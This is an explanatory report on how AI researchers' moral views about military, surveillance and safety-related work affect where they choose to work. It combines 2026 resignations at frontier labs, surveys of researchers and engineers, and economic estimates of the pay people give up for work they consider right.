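# How AI researchers' moral preferences affect where they work, and the consequences for labs, governments and militaries

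## Who are AI researchers, who employs them, and how can morals affect their choice?

AI researchers are the scientists and engineers who design, train and test artificial intelligence systems. This report focuses on those who work on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Few people have that experience and several very rich companies want to hire them, so they can be choosier about employers than most other employees. Some of them choose partly on moral grounds. They turn down employers, resign or refuse projects because they think the work is wrong, or take jobs because they think the work is right. This report calls these motives moral preferences, and they include the wish to serve one's country.

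If AI researchers' moral preferences about where they work are strong and widely shared, they could affect which companies get the best staff and whether militaries and governments can get the AI expertise they want. If pay outweighs these preferences, they matter mostly to the researchers themselves.

### The workers

Job titles are a limited guide to who is an AI researcher. A research scientist traditionally proposes and tests new ideas, and usually has a doctorate. A research engineer writes the code that makes experiments run on thousands of chips. At the leading companies the two jobs overlap heavily, and OpenAI and Anthropic give many people in both the title "member of technical staff". Very senior people can hold that title too. Max Schwarzer was OpenAI's vice president of research until March 2026 and then became a member of technical staff at Anthropic, according to exchange4media's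 *OpenAI’s VP of Research Max Schwarzer joins Anthropic* (2026).

*Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports figures from Zeki Data, a British data company that tracked 20,900 people in research and advanced-engineering roles at 10 companies, using public information compiled in August 2026. The count includes research scientists, research engineers, machine-learning engineers, applied scientists and members of technical staff. It excludes managers, executives, interns, and customer-facing and non-technical staff. Under this definition, Schwarzer would have been excluded as a vice president but included a week later. Because Zeki relies on public information, the true number at those companies may be higher. The count also excludes people at universities, government bodies and other companies.

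Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) used a looser definition and got a far bigger number. It drew on another Zeki dataset, which finds people through visible output such as papers and new models. It counted 220,520 AI authors and inventors in the United States in 2025, 50,460 in India and 48,520 in Germany, but did not cover China. Most of these people probably don't work on anything close to frontier models; healthcare and bioinformatics is among the most common specialisms. The number who could lead the training of a frontier model must be much smaller than 20,900, but nobody seems to have a good count.

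Company headcounts are a poor substitute for a count of researchers because they include other staff. In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, Denain and Hutcheson (2026), of the research group Epoch AI, found that openings in sales and similar "go-to-market" work were increasing fast. A petition from a lab's "employees" may therefore be signed by fairly few researchers.

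### The employers

Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, dominate the field's output. Epoch AI listed 95 notable models for 2025, chosen by hand for technical advance, historical significance or citations. Stanford HAI counted 87 from industry and one from academia. OpenAI produced the most (19), followed by Google (12) and Alibaba (11). Besides pay and shares, frontier labs offer researchers computing power that is hard to find elsewhere.

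Hiring in the wider market has also become more concentrated. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tracked job changes in the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia. The top tenth of hiring firms took 73.0% of moves out of AI jobs in 2022, up from 55.8% in 2010. The study defines AI jobs broadly, since a keyword in the title or description is enough, and Walmart ranks among the ten most central American firms. Its data also stop at about the time ChatGPT appeared. On average, 72.6% of the most central American firms in the AI market kept that position from one year to the next, compared with 90.5% in the rest of the labour market. So a researcher with moral objections has fewer large employers to choose from than the size of the field suggests, but those employers may not keep their position.

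Universities offer freedom to choose problems and to publish, and they train many AI researchers. In the Stanford figures, 42% of the American authors and inventors hold a doctorate. Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab, used to attract researchers with similar freedom, but it has since put a six-month embargo on some sensitive papers and moved more of its staff towards product work. A former engineer told Nolan that people who came before 2023 "thought they were joining an AI research lab".

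Governments hire from the same pool for bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, which test frontier models for dangerous abilities. Armed forces employ some specialists directly and buy much of the other expertise they need from defence companies, which range from older contractors like Lockheed Martin to newer software-heavy firms like Palantir and Anduril.

Some frontier labs are now also defence suppliers. *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (王, 2026), a Chinese-language account of BBC interviews with technology workers, reports that Google, OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft, SpaceX, Oracle, Nvidia and the startup Reflection signed agreements in 2026 for military use of their AI. A researcher who would never have applied to an arms maker can now end up contributing to military systems without changing jobs.

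### Four moral motives

News stories about people leaving AI companies "over ethics" run together motives that have little to do with each other.

One is refusal of military or surveillance work. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, left Google DeepMind in October 2026 after three years. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, stressed that her reason was current military contracts, as opposed to speculative fears of an AI apocalypse. She objected to the company's growing work with the American and Israeli militaries as a direction. Other refusals are narrower. Caitlin Kalinowski resigned from OpenAI in March 2026 over its Pentagon deal, but her statement, which Oreskovic (2026) quoted in a Fortune newsletter, granted that AI "has an important role in national security". Her objection was to surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight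 and to lethal autonomy without human authorisation. An employer might keep someone like Kalinowski by tightening a contract. With Liguori that probably wouldn't be enough. (Kalinowski ran hardware and operations in the robotics division, and OpenAI pointed out in a statement carried by The Decoder's *OpenAI hardware and robotics leader quits over military deal* (2026) that she was not a researcher.)

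Another moral concern is that advanced AI will escape human control or help somebody kill a great many people, whoever the customer is. This fear has led people to leave frontier labs and also to found one. Seven people left OpenAI and started Anthropic in 2021, citing differences over AI safety, according to the investment site inter.capital. Anthropic then became a frontier lab, and in its leaked prospectus it expressed a fear that AI could end humanity, as reported by Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s leaked IPO prospectus details steep losses, rapid growth*. Defenders of this position usually argue that someone will build the technology anyway, so careful people should be among those in front, while critics usually reply that one more competitor makes everyone hurry. Andreas Kirsch, a researcher who left DeepMind in October 2026, told the BBC that Google's governance was inadequate for safely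 developing artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. He also considered it inadequate for deploying AI in military and classified settings, so a tally that allows only one motive per resignation would misclassify his.

People also object to things their employer does outside their own work. René Mayrhofer, a Google director who was responsible for Android security and was not an AI researcher, complained in his farewell note that management had "quietly abandoned" its carbon-neutral goals because of AI's energy use, and called the Pentagon deal worse, according to Business Insider's *A Google Director Quit Over the Company's Pentagon AI Deal* (2026). Alex Turner, an AI researcher at DeepMind, first objected to Google's cloud sales to parts of the US Department of Homeland Security, whose officers had killed at least two people that January. According to his account,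 *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, the campaign against these sales later widened to include military AI.

The remaining motive is a wish to defend one's country or to make AI safe. It gives people a reason to take a job, while the other three mostly give them reasons to avoid one. In June 2025 the US Army commissioned four technology executives as part-time lieutenant colonels in its reserve, including Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's chief research officer, and Kevin Weil, then its chief product officer. Patriotism is the most obvious explanation, though business interests may also have played a part, since OpenAI won a Pentagon contract that same month. The wish to make AI safe can likewise lead a researcher to join a safety team at a company that a colleague with the same fears has just left.

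A single military contract can thus repel one candidate and attract another, for reasons both would call moral. Sometimes one person weighs both sides. In a heading in his longer account, Turner grants that a company can "work with Western democracies" to "beat China", but adds that this doesn't require giving in to every demand from President Trump.

### Exit, voice and reputation

*Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), by the economist Albert Hirschman, introduced the standard terms for what people do when they dislike where an organisation is going. Exit means leaving, and voice means trying to change the organisation from inside. A believable threat to leave gives a complaint more weight, but when leaving is easy, the people who care most may go first, and the organisation then loses its strongest internal critics. AI researchers can change jobs unusually easily, so both effects should be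 strong among them.

Turner tried to influence Google before leaving. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, he says he spent several months asking senior and respected people inside and outside the company to act, and nearly all declined. He lobbied Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, over lunch, and proposed a framework that, by his account, nobody evaluated. He left after Google signed the deal.

Employees can also exercise voice collectively or through a company's rules. DeepMind staff in Britain began a bid to form what would be the first union at a frontier lab (Nolan, 2026, *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*). Anthropic plans to give its employees a special class of voting share (Anthropic, 2026, *Form S-1 Registration Statement*). These shares will give employees modest influence, since employees can use them to vote only on a limited set of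 matters, and a company belonging to the co-founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder business.

There are two kinds of evidence about what researchers want. Stated preferences are what people say they would choose, for instance in a survey, and revealed preferences are what their actual choices show. People give up nothing by answering a survey, so they may overstate how much they would really sacrifice. They do give something up when they choose a job, but jobs differ in several ways at once. If a researcher takes an offer of $1 million a year over one of $1.5 million, the other features of the lower-paid job must together be worth at least $500,000 a year more to them. The choice doesn't show how much of that was conscience and how much was better colleagues or more chips.

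Schwarzer's move is an example of this difficulty. Anthropic is known for caring about safety, but in announcing the move Schwarzer cited a return to hands-on research in reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding good results, and trusted colleagues who had already gone there. That trust might be partly moral, but the announcement doesn't make this clear. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) lists money, shares acquired before a stock-market listing, computing power, influence, technical freedom, status and ideology as reasons why top researchers move. Five current and former DeepMind staff gave Nolan a similar mix of reasons for the lab's losses: cash and shares from rivals, low morale and frustration about Google's place in the race. They did not list military contracts, although Liguori, Kirsch and Turner left over them that same year. Five interviews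 are weak evidence, but they are a reason not to assume that the resignations that make the news are typical.

Researchers respond to an employer's ethical reputation, meaning what they believe about how responsibly it behaves, whether or not they are right. Google told the BBC that it reviews public-sector contracts through a consistent process, follows its AI principles and gives staff safe channels for concerns. Liguori had lost confidence that the company was true to its stated values, and told the BBC that colleagues were afraid to speak. Her distrust drove her decision, and would have done so even if Google's account were correct. A good reputation can also be mistaken. Outsiders can check a few things, such as Anthropic's legal duty as a public benefit corporation to balance stockholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose, but a company's legal form is weak evidence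 of how its managers behave under pressure.

### Where morals can act

Moral preferences can affect an employer at three points, and they leave different traces at each.

Moral preferences affect whom a lab attracts. This effect is the hardest to see because people who never apply leave no record. A good reputation can also undermine itself, because once an admired lab is about to make its staff rich, people who don't admire it apply too. Axios reports, citing an unnamed source, that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has worried about recruits coming for the money instead of the mission.

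Researchers' moral preferences also affect whom an employer keeps. Resignations are easier to count than people who never apply, but only some of those who resign give their reasons. Liguori told the BBC that, in principle, she is barred from criticising Google for the rest of her life, but she spoke anyway. Others under similar terms presumably leave quietly and look like ordinary job-changers. People who stay may do so because they approve of the employer, have unvested shares, or believe they can do more good inside.

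Morals also affect what staff will agree to build. Someone can refuse an assignment, ask for a transfer or demand conditions without resigning. This works best when there is a distinct project to refuse, and is much harder with a general-purpose model. Google's deal, for example, puts Gemini itself on classified networks, so an engineer who improves Gemini for schoolchildren may also be improving it for the Pentagon. The argument then shifts from the work to the terms of the contract, over which an individual engineer has very little say. According to 王, Kirsch complained that Google itself appeared to have no right to control or veto how the Pentagon used its AI.

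## What do AI researchers say about working for militaries and governments?

Most AI researchers who answer surveys oppose building weapons that pick and attack targets without a human. Far fewer object to other military work, such as logistics or disaster relief. They also trust the armed forces much less than the American public does. The best evidence comes from three surveys run between 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and most people invited did not reply.

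### Researchers who publish at top conferences

*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of researchers with papers at NeurIPS or ICML, two of the leading machine-learning conferences. The team emailed 3,030 of them in September and October 2019, and 524 (17%) answered at least some of the questions. About half of the respondents worked in North America and a third in Europe.

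Each respondent gave an opinion on two kinds of work, chosen at random from three: lethal autonomous weapons, surveillance technology for intelligence agencies, and algorithms for military logistics. The questionnaire defined the weapons as systems that can target and fire on their own once a human has activated them. Respondents said whether they supported or opposed researchers in their country doing this work for its military or intelligence agencies. The share strongly opposed was 58% for the weapons, 20% for surveillance and 6% for logistics. On a scale from -2 (strongly oppose) to 2 (strongly support), the averages were -1.3, -0.3 and 0.5, so respondents on average slightly favoured logistics work.

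People who opposed a kind of work also said what they would do if their organisation took it up. Among opponents of autonomous weapons, 75% said they would avoid the project and 42% said they would resign or threaten to resign. Of everyone asked about these weapons, including those who didn't oppose them, 31% said they would resign or threaten to resign and a quarter said they would speak out publicly.

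The 31% doesn't predict how many researchers at frontier labs would resign. It combines resigning with threatening to resign, which is much easier to do. 80% of respondents worked in academia, so most were presumably imagining a decision by their university. Answering a survey also doesn't commit anyone to act, so the share who would really leave is probably a good deal lower.

Zhang and colleagues also asked about Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used computer vision to support military operations. Google decided not to renew its Maven contract after staff protests, and 59% of respondents supported that decision while 9% opposed it. The questionnaire described Maven as image analysis and did not mention autonomous weapons, so many researchers' objections seem to go further than weapons that fire by themselves.

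### Whom they trust

The same respondents rated how much they trusted various organisations to shape advanced AI in the public's best interests, on a scale from 0 (no trust) to 3 (a great deal). The table compares their average ratings with those from a 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults.

| Organisation | AI researchers, 2019 | US public, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Non-governmental scientific organisations | 2.12 | 1.35 |
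| Intergovernmental research organisations | 2.08 | 1.30 |
| United Nations | 1.74 | 1.06 |
| Microsoft | 1.43 | 1.26 |
| Google | 1.35 | 1.20 |
| US government | 0.94 | 1.05 |
| US military | 0.73 | 1.56 |
| Facebook | 0.58 | 0.78 |

The researchers put the most trust in organizations that build very little AI. Their trust scores were 1.98 for the European Union, 1.50 for OpenAI, 1.37 for DeepMind and 0.38 for the Chinese government.

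The figure for the US military comes from only 56 researchers, all working in the United States, and the two surveys were worded slightly differently. But the gap between 0.73 and 1.56 is nearly eight times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Where researchers work may matter more. The 19 respondents from industry gave the US military an average of 1.00, against 0.54 from the 39 academics. If staff at frontier labs resemble the industry respondents, their average is closer to the public's than 0.73 is, though still some way below it.

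Trust in China's institutions varied widely with where researchers had studied. Those with a first degree from China rated their trust in the Chinese government at 1.30 and the Chinese military at 1.01, while those with an American first degree rated them at 0.14 and 0.27. Researchers educated in China also trusted companies more, both Chinese ones (1.59 against 0.54 for Tencent) and American ones (1.90 against 1.38 for Microsoft). They trusted the US military less than American-educated researchers did (0.56 against 0.92), but only 15 and 17 people answered, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Views on military work varied much less, and every group opposed autonomous weapons most and logistics least.

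Researchers considered treaties against the misuse of autonomous weapons almost as important as the public did, rating them 2.47 out of 3 on average, compared with the public's 2.58. The two groups disagreed much more about the importance of reducing the risks of US-China competition over AI. The public rated it 2.52 and researchers 1.77, their lowest score for any of the 13 issues on their list. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some researchers may have thought the risks were real but doubted that companies and governments could manage them. Even so, "we must beat China" would probably have been a weaker recruiting pitch to these researchers than to other Americans.

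### AI workers in American industry

A survey of staff at American companies had more encouraging results for the Pentagon. *“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”* (Aiken, Kagan and Page, 2020) takes its title from two respondents' reasons for and against working with the Pentagon. Between March and May 2020, the researchers, who worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), emailed about 4,000 people who listed AI skills on LinkedIn and worked for AI companies in six American metropolitan areas. They got 160 responses.

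Of the 140 who answered the main question, 38% felt positive about working on an AI project with Pentagon funding, 39% felt neutral and 24% felt negative. Even if these people were a random sample, the margin of error on the 24% would be about seven points.

People's willingness to work on a military project depended heavily on its purpose. Aiken and colleagues gave each person one of five descriptions of a Pentagon contract that their employer might bid for. Of those asked about predicting extreme weather for disaster relief in the United States, 86% were willing to help. Only 42% of those asked about augmented-reality headsets for American soldiers in combat were willing to work on them, though that group was small (8 of 19 people). The most common reaction to the battlefield projects was to avoid working on them, and very few people considered resigning or protesting in public.

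When respondents gave reasons in their own words, about 65% said the best reason to take such work was to do good, most often for their country, and 59% said the best reason to refuse was harm. But when they chose from a list of benefits, they most often picked interesting problems. Paperwork and restrictions on publishing also put some of them off, so researchers may refuse military work for reasons that aren't moral.

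People who already felt positive and people who felt negative responded to different things. A greater threat from foreign adversaries would make 40% of the positive group more willing, but only 9% of the negative group. Administrative or non-combat work would make 25% of the positive group and 45% of the negative group more willing. Recruiters who talk about foreign threats may therefore mostly persuade people who already felt positive. The Pentagon had adopted ethical principles for AI in February 2020, but 67% of respondents were not at all familiar with them. After a chance to read them, more than half said the principles made no difference to their willingness, and nearly all the others said the principles made them more willing.

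Many respondents wouldn't have known whether they were already doing military work. Only 17% said they always knew who funded their projects.

Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Aiken and colleagues asked whether people would take a job inside government. The nearest evidence comes from 67 of the CSET respondents, who rated federal agencies. Most rated the National Science Foundation, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, favourably. They liked the Department of Homeland Security least. So AI workers may judge each agency separately, and may have more goodwill towards a civilian science body than towards the Pentagon as a whole.

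### Software engineers and the RAND scenarios

RAND, a non-profit research institute, ran the largest of the three surveys and published it in 2022 as *Exploring the Civil-Military Divide over Artificial Intelligence*. According to *Study Finds No Unbridgeable Divide Between Pentagon, Silicon Valley Over Military Use of AI* (Edwards, 2022), it surveyed 1,178 software engineers between December 2020 and April 2021. They came from three large Silicon Valley companies, defence contractors and the alumni of leading computer science departments. Most were probably not AI researchers in the sense of people who design and train models.

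RAND asked people how comfortable they were with various ways the US military might use AI. The scenarios varied in distance from the battlefield, destructiveness and how closely a human supervised the system, according to a RAND summary reproduced in UNDEF's *La inteligencia artificial (IA) es clave para el ejército de EEUU*. About a third of the Silicon Valley respondents were uncomfortable with lethal uses. Human supervision made a large difference, and 71% of RAND's respondents were uncomfortable with AI using lethal force unsupervised, according to CSET's *DOD and the U.S. Tech Sector Relationship*, a later comparison of the two industry surveys. Respondents were overwhelmingly comfortable with AI auditing financial transactions, helping in natural disasters, optimising battlefield supply chains and even intercepting unmanned weapons by force.

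Nearly 90% of these engineers thought military force was justified to defend the United States and its NATO allies against foreign aggression, and more than three quarters in each group saw China and Russia as serious threats. They trusted the chief executives of technology companies almost as little as they trusted elected officials. By contrast, more than 75% of respondents in the CSET survey trusted their own employer to develop AI in the public's interest. People may think better of their own employer than of chief executives in general, but the samples differ too much to be sure.

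### Why the results seem to conflict

Zhang and colleagues described researchers as "overwhelmingly opposed" to work on autonomous weapons, while RAND found no "unbridgeable divide" between Silicon Valley and the Pentagon. Both findings can be right because they are based on answers to different questions.

| Kind of work | Zhang and colleagues | Aiken and colleagues | RAND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons that kill without human supervision | 58% strongly opposed | Not asked | 71% uncomfortable |
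| Other combat uses | Not asked | 42% willing to work on headsets for US soldiers | About a third in Silicon Valley uncomfortable with lethal uses in general |
| Logistics or disaster relief | 6% strongly opposed | 86% willing to work on US disaster relief | Overwhelmingly comfortable |

Respondents in different surveys gave similar answers to similar questions. In the conference survey, 31% of the people asked about autonomous weapons work said they would resign or threaten to over it. They were 42% of those who opposed the work, which implies that about three quarters of the people asked opposed it at least somewhat, close to RAND's 71%. The conference respondents were mostly academics in many countries, and RAND's were software engineers in the United States, some of them at defence contractors. Few people in any of the surveys objected to work on logistics or disaster relief.

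Differences in who was surveyed probably explain some of the remaining gap. In the CSET survey, 81% of respondents who gave their citizenship were American, and for a researcher in Paris, helping the Pentagon means helping a foreign military. The surveys also asked about different attitudes. Zhang and colleagues asked what other researchers should do, Aiken and colleagues asked what respondents would do themselves, and RAND asked what they were comfortable with the military doing. An engineer can be comfortable with the army using AI to manage its supplies and still not want to build the system.

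### Who did not answer

The response rates were 17% for the conference survey, 4% for CSET's and 1.1% for RAND's. If people who didn't reply think differently from those who did, the results of all three surveys are biased, and RAND's larger number of responses doesn't correct this.

Zhang and colleagues compared their respondents with a random sample of 446 people who had not replied. Respondents were more likely to be academics (80% vs. 68%) and doctoral students (33% vs. 20%), and they had fewer citations. The survey therefore underrepresents the established researchers whom frontier labs compete hardest to hire. Those researchers could view the military more or less favorably than the respondents did.

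Aiken and colleagues tested whether the topic itself put people off. They sent some invitations that left out any mention of defence or security, and the response rate barely changed. Their respondents also matched the people they had targeted in location and company size. This is mildly reassuring, but it doesn't show that the 4% who replied held typical opinions, and the authors call their results only "a first step". (CSET's later comparison gives different figures for what appears to be the same survey: 164 responses, a 1.4% response rate and a date of 2019. The original report documents its method in detail and is the safer source.)

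The Pentagon paid for RAND's survey, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Exploring Civil-Military Views Regarding AI and Related Technologies*. If people knew this, those who dislike the Pentagon may have been less likely to take part, which would make the engineers look friendlier to the military than they are.

### Does contact with the military change minds?

RAND suggested that more meetings between Silicon Valley engineers and military staff might build trust. Some of the CSET results seem to support this. People who had worked for an employer with Pentagon-funded projects felt more positive about such work, especially if they had worked on the projects themselves. So did people who knew more about the Pentagon's AI projects.

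But people who already like the military may be the ones who volunteer for its projects and read about them. Some self-selection certainly happens. Some CSET respondents said concerns about the Pentagon had affected their choice of employer or project. In RAND's survey, almost 20% of the engineers at defence contractors had served in the armed forces, compared with less than 2% of those in Silicon Valley.

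Aiken and colleagues make a more useful comparison in an endnote to the CSET report. They checked federal records to see whether each respondent's current employer had held a Pentagon contract since 2015. Self-selection should matter less here, because most respondents worked at companies with more than 10,000 employees, and few people join a company that size because of one defence contract. Employees of companies with contracts were no more positive than other respondents. Aiken and colleagues attribute this to many of those employees being unaware of the contracts or having nothing to do with them. That is plausible, but if so, the comparison is weak evidence about people who work closely with the military. Surveying the same engineers before and after a military project would be a much better test, and none of the three surveys did this.

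### Since 2021

We found no comparable survey of AI researchers from 2025 or 2026. Tkeshelashvili (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, surveyed policymakers, military planners and technical experts, but these people already work in national security, so their answers don't show what researchers at labs think.

Morning Consult (2026) polled 1,976 US adults on 25 February 2026, during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models. Only 21% favoured deploying AI-controlled weapons, while 49% supported research on them without deployment. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports that 79% in the same poll said a human should always make the final decision before any use of lethal force, including 81% of Democrats and 81% of Republicans. A researcher who refuses to work on fully autonomous weapons is therefore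 taking a fairly ordinary position.

In that dispute, two coalitions that included employees of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI urged their companies to refuse the Pentagon's demands for unrestricted use of AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* (2026). Letters like these come from people who feel strongly enough to sign, and can't show how many of their colleagues agree.

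The older surveys can't fill the gap, partly because the employers and the work have changed. When Zhang and colleagues asked about trust in OpenAI, it had only recently stopped being a pure non-profit, and Anthropic did not exist. They also asked about logistics, surveillance and weapons separately. Now that general-purpose models such as Gemini run on classified networks, a researcher who would have accepted logistics work but refused weapons work in 2019 may face a single decision about both.

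There is especially little evidence on how researchers view surveillance work. Kalinowski left OpenAI partly over surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight, but the 2019 survey question was about tools that help intelligence agencies analyse images, video, sound and text, without specifying whose. A new survey would need to ask staff at frontier labs which contract terms they could accept and what they would give up to avoid working under the others.

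## How much pay will people give up for work they think is right?

Surveys show which jobs researchers object to, but not how much pay they would give up to avoid them. Economists have estimated this for other workers, usually by comparing pay in jobs that people admire more or less. Most of their estimates for real jobs lie between 4% and 25% of pay. A researcher who leaves a frontier lab for a university or a government body can easily lose more than half, so preferences of that size would keep few people out of the labs. They could matter much more when two labs offer similar pay.

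### How an objection turns into a pay difference

A compensating wage differential is the extra pay workers require to take a job with an unwelcome feature, or the pay they give up for a welcome one. Dangerous work is the usual example, but economists have long applied the idea to disreputable work too. Adam Smith wrote in 1776 that opera singers and dancers earned "exorbitant rewards" partly because the public looked down on their work. He argued that if opinion changed, more people would apply and pay would fall.

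Schneider, Brun and Weber (2024), in *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work*, turned this into a simple model. A worker accepts a job when

pay − cost of effort − (worker's concern about immorality × perceived immorality of the job) ≥ value of the best alternative

The product in brackets is the extra pay this worker needs. It is zero if the worker doesn't care about the morality of the job, or if nobody thinks the job immoral. As an employer raises its pay, it attracts the least concerned people first. It can stop raising pay once it has enough staff, so the wage depends on how much extra the last person hired needs.

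Suppose that 1,000 people are qualified for a job and would all do it for $200,000 if they thought it harmless. Of these, 700 have no objection to the work. The other 300 want extra pay, in amounts spread evenly between $20,000 and $320,000. An employer that needs 600 people can pay $200,000 and hire only people who don't object. An employer that needs 800 must also hire the 100 least reluctant objectors, and the last of them wants an extra $120,000. If everyone gets the same pay, the 700 people with no objection get the extra $120,000 too.

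If only a minority of workers strongly object to an employer, their objections may have no effect on wages, even though they change who works there. Equal pay at two companies therefore doesn't show that nobody objects to either of them. In the CSET survey, 24% of AI workers felt negative about Pentagon-funded projects. If that were true of everyone with the right skills, most employers could staff such projects without paying a premium.

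The model works less well when people aren't interchangeable. If only a dozen people know how to do something and half of them object, the employer may have to win over a particular objector. Frontier labs negotiate with senior researchers one at a time, so they could pay that person more without raising anyone else's pay. The effect of some objections would then show up in a few private contracts but not in the average wage.

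### A hypothetical researcher

Imagine a researcher whose satisfaction with a job is the natural logarithm of yearly pay plus a moral term:

satisfaction = ln(pay) + m

Here *m* is zero in a job the researcher thinks wrong and positive in one they think right. The logarithm makes an extra $100,000 matter less to someone who is already rich. The researcher should move when *m* is greater than ln(current pay ÷ new pay).

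| Current job | Preferred job | Moral term needed to move |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $800,000 | 0.22 |
| $400,000 | $200,000 | 0.69 |
| $1 million | $500,000 | 0.69 |
| $1 million | $300,000 | 1.20 |
| $1 million, plus $400,000 a year from savings | $300,000, plus $400,000 a year from savings | 0.69 |

Someone with a moral term of 0.8 would accept a pay cut of up to 55%, so they would leave a $400,000 job at a lab for a $200,000 job elsewhere. If the lab then raised its pay to $1 million while the alternative rose only to $300,000, the same person would stay, even with the same moral views, because leaving would now mean a 70% cut. They would still leave $1 million for $500,000, because the decision depends on the ratio of the two salaries. Rising lab pay therefore reduces the effect of a fixed moral preference only if other employers' pay rises by a smaller percentage, which is likely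 for universities and for governments with fixed salary scales.

Savings have the opposite effect. In the last row of the table, the researcher has $10 million and spends 4% of it each year. Moving to the $300,000 job halves their income instead of cutting it by 70%, and the person with a moral term of 0.8 would take it. High pay can keep people in a job for some years and later make it easier for them to leave.

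The logarithm is only an assumption. Researchers who compare their pay with their colleagues' might mind a cut more than the formula implies, while those who already have all they want might barely notice it. The moral term may also shrink if a researcher spends years among colleagues who think the work is fine.

### What people accept in practice

Comparing different people's wages can hide how much pay they give up for work they prefer, because the most able people often get both higher pay and better conditions. Stern (1999), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, avoided this problem by asking postdoctoral biologists about all the job offers they had received before accepting one, then comparing the offers made to the same person. Firms that let their scientists publish offered about 25% less on average. This difference did not appear when Stern compared different scientists with each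 other.

The sample was small, and wanting to publish has more to do with curiosity and recognition than with morals. But the method would be very useful for studying AI researchers' pay. If the most admired lab also attracts the best researchers, its salaries will be high, and anyone comparing average pay across labs would wrongly conclude that its reputation doesn't save it money. Comparing rival offers to the same researcher would give much better evidence.

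The largest study of a more clearly moral preference concerns the environment. In *The Sustainability Wage Gap*, Krueger, Metzger and Wu (2026) used records of Sweden's whole private-sector workforce from 2001 to 2017. They asked 300 people online to rate how environmentally sustainable 95 sectors seemed, then compared wages in the top-rated fifth with wages elsewhere. The main analysis covers men, because Sweden's military enlistment tests measured their ability.

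Krueger and colleagues found that workers in the most sustainable sectors earned about 8% less than similar workers in the same occupation. The gap was 13% for generic occupations that exist in nearly every sector, and 5% for people who had worked in both sustainable and less sustainable sectors. Low ability doesn't explain these gaps, since workers in sustainable sectors had more schooling and higher test scores. The study found no sign of shorter hours, and faster raises don't explain the gap either, because it was still there after more than ten years with an employer.

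Comparisons between sectors can't easily rule out that polluting industries pay more because they are more profitable and share some of the profit with their staff. When Krueger and colleagues compared firms within the same industry, those with the best environmental ratings paid about 4% less. This is probably the most reliable of their estimates, although it covers mainly large listed firms. They also found that firms paid higher wages in years when they received bad publicity about their environmental, social or governance record. If the same is true of AI, a scandal could raise a lab's wage bill even if nobody resigns.

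Schneider and colleagues had people in Switzerland rate how immoral various industries were, with weapons and tobacco among the worst, and matched the ratings to wage data. An industry rated one standard deviation more immoral than another paid between 7.4% and 14.8% more, depending on how they chose the industries and who rated them. These figures account for differences in workers, jobs and industry size, but industries rated as immoral may have other drawbacks that the data don't cover.

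Researchers created small labour markets in a laboratory, where they could change the morality of a job and nothing else. In one experiment, 240 participants competed to give advice to a client. In some markets, the work was harmless. In the others, the job was to recommend an option that earned the client nothing and cut a donation to UNICEF by the price of one child's malaria treatment. Wages for the harmless work settled near 2.90 Swiss francs, while the dishonest job paid 2.58 francs more on average.

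Participants had earlier played a dice game in which they could lie for money. Of those who had lied for gain, 91% offered to do the dishonest job in a typical round, compared with 62% of the more honest group. About a fifth of the more honest group refused in every round, although they could have asked for up to 50 francs. They might have accepted if the stakes had been higher. Nearly three quarters of participants belonged to the more honest group, so employers couldn't fill all their jobs without hiring some of them, and the wage rose as the model predicts.

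The second experiment is more relevant to AI because it tested the argument that refusing is pointless if someone else will do the work. The immoral job was to send out a false statement about gun violence and move donations from a gun-safety group to the National Rifle Association. A computer filled any job that people refused, so refusing couldn't prevent the harm. People who took the job could reduce the harm slightly by paying a small sum. Somebody who cared only about consequences therefore had good reason to apply, but people with stronger moral concerns still avoided the job more often, and it again paid more than neutral work. One participant gave up substantial earnings and left the session, despite knowing that this wouldn't change the donations.

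Many AI researchers probably don't want to build a system they think is wrong, even if they accept that a rival would build it anyway. Schneider and colleagues also tested a job that did good, and it paid no less than the neutral one, so only aversion to bad work affected wages. The Swedish results fit either motive, since paying 8% less in clean sectors is the same as paying about 9% more in the others. If aversion is the main motive, a lab with a bad reputation will have to pay researchers extra, but an admired lab won't be able to pay them much less than an ordinary one does.

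*Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements* (Burbano, 2016) found some evidence that workers will accept less pay from a socially responsible employer. It used two field experiments on online job sites, where the workers didn't know they were being studied. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do tiny tasks for a few cents, 434 workers stated the lowest payment they would accept for a one-minute task. Those who had read about the employer's charitable giving asked for about 12% less, though the difference was only marginally significant. Workers with perfect ratings normally asked for about 7 cents more than others, but gave up most of this premium after reading the message.

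On Elance, a site for freelancers, 79 people bid for data-entry jobs. Those who read that the company wanted to benefit the community and the environment bid $73 on average, 44% less than the $131 average for the rest. A few very high bids account for part of the gap. Leaving out the most extreme bids and adjusting for differences between the bidders reduces it from about $57 to $28.

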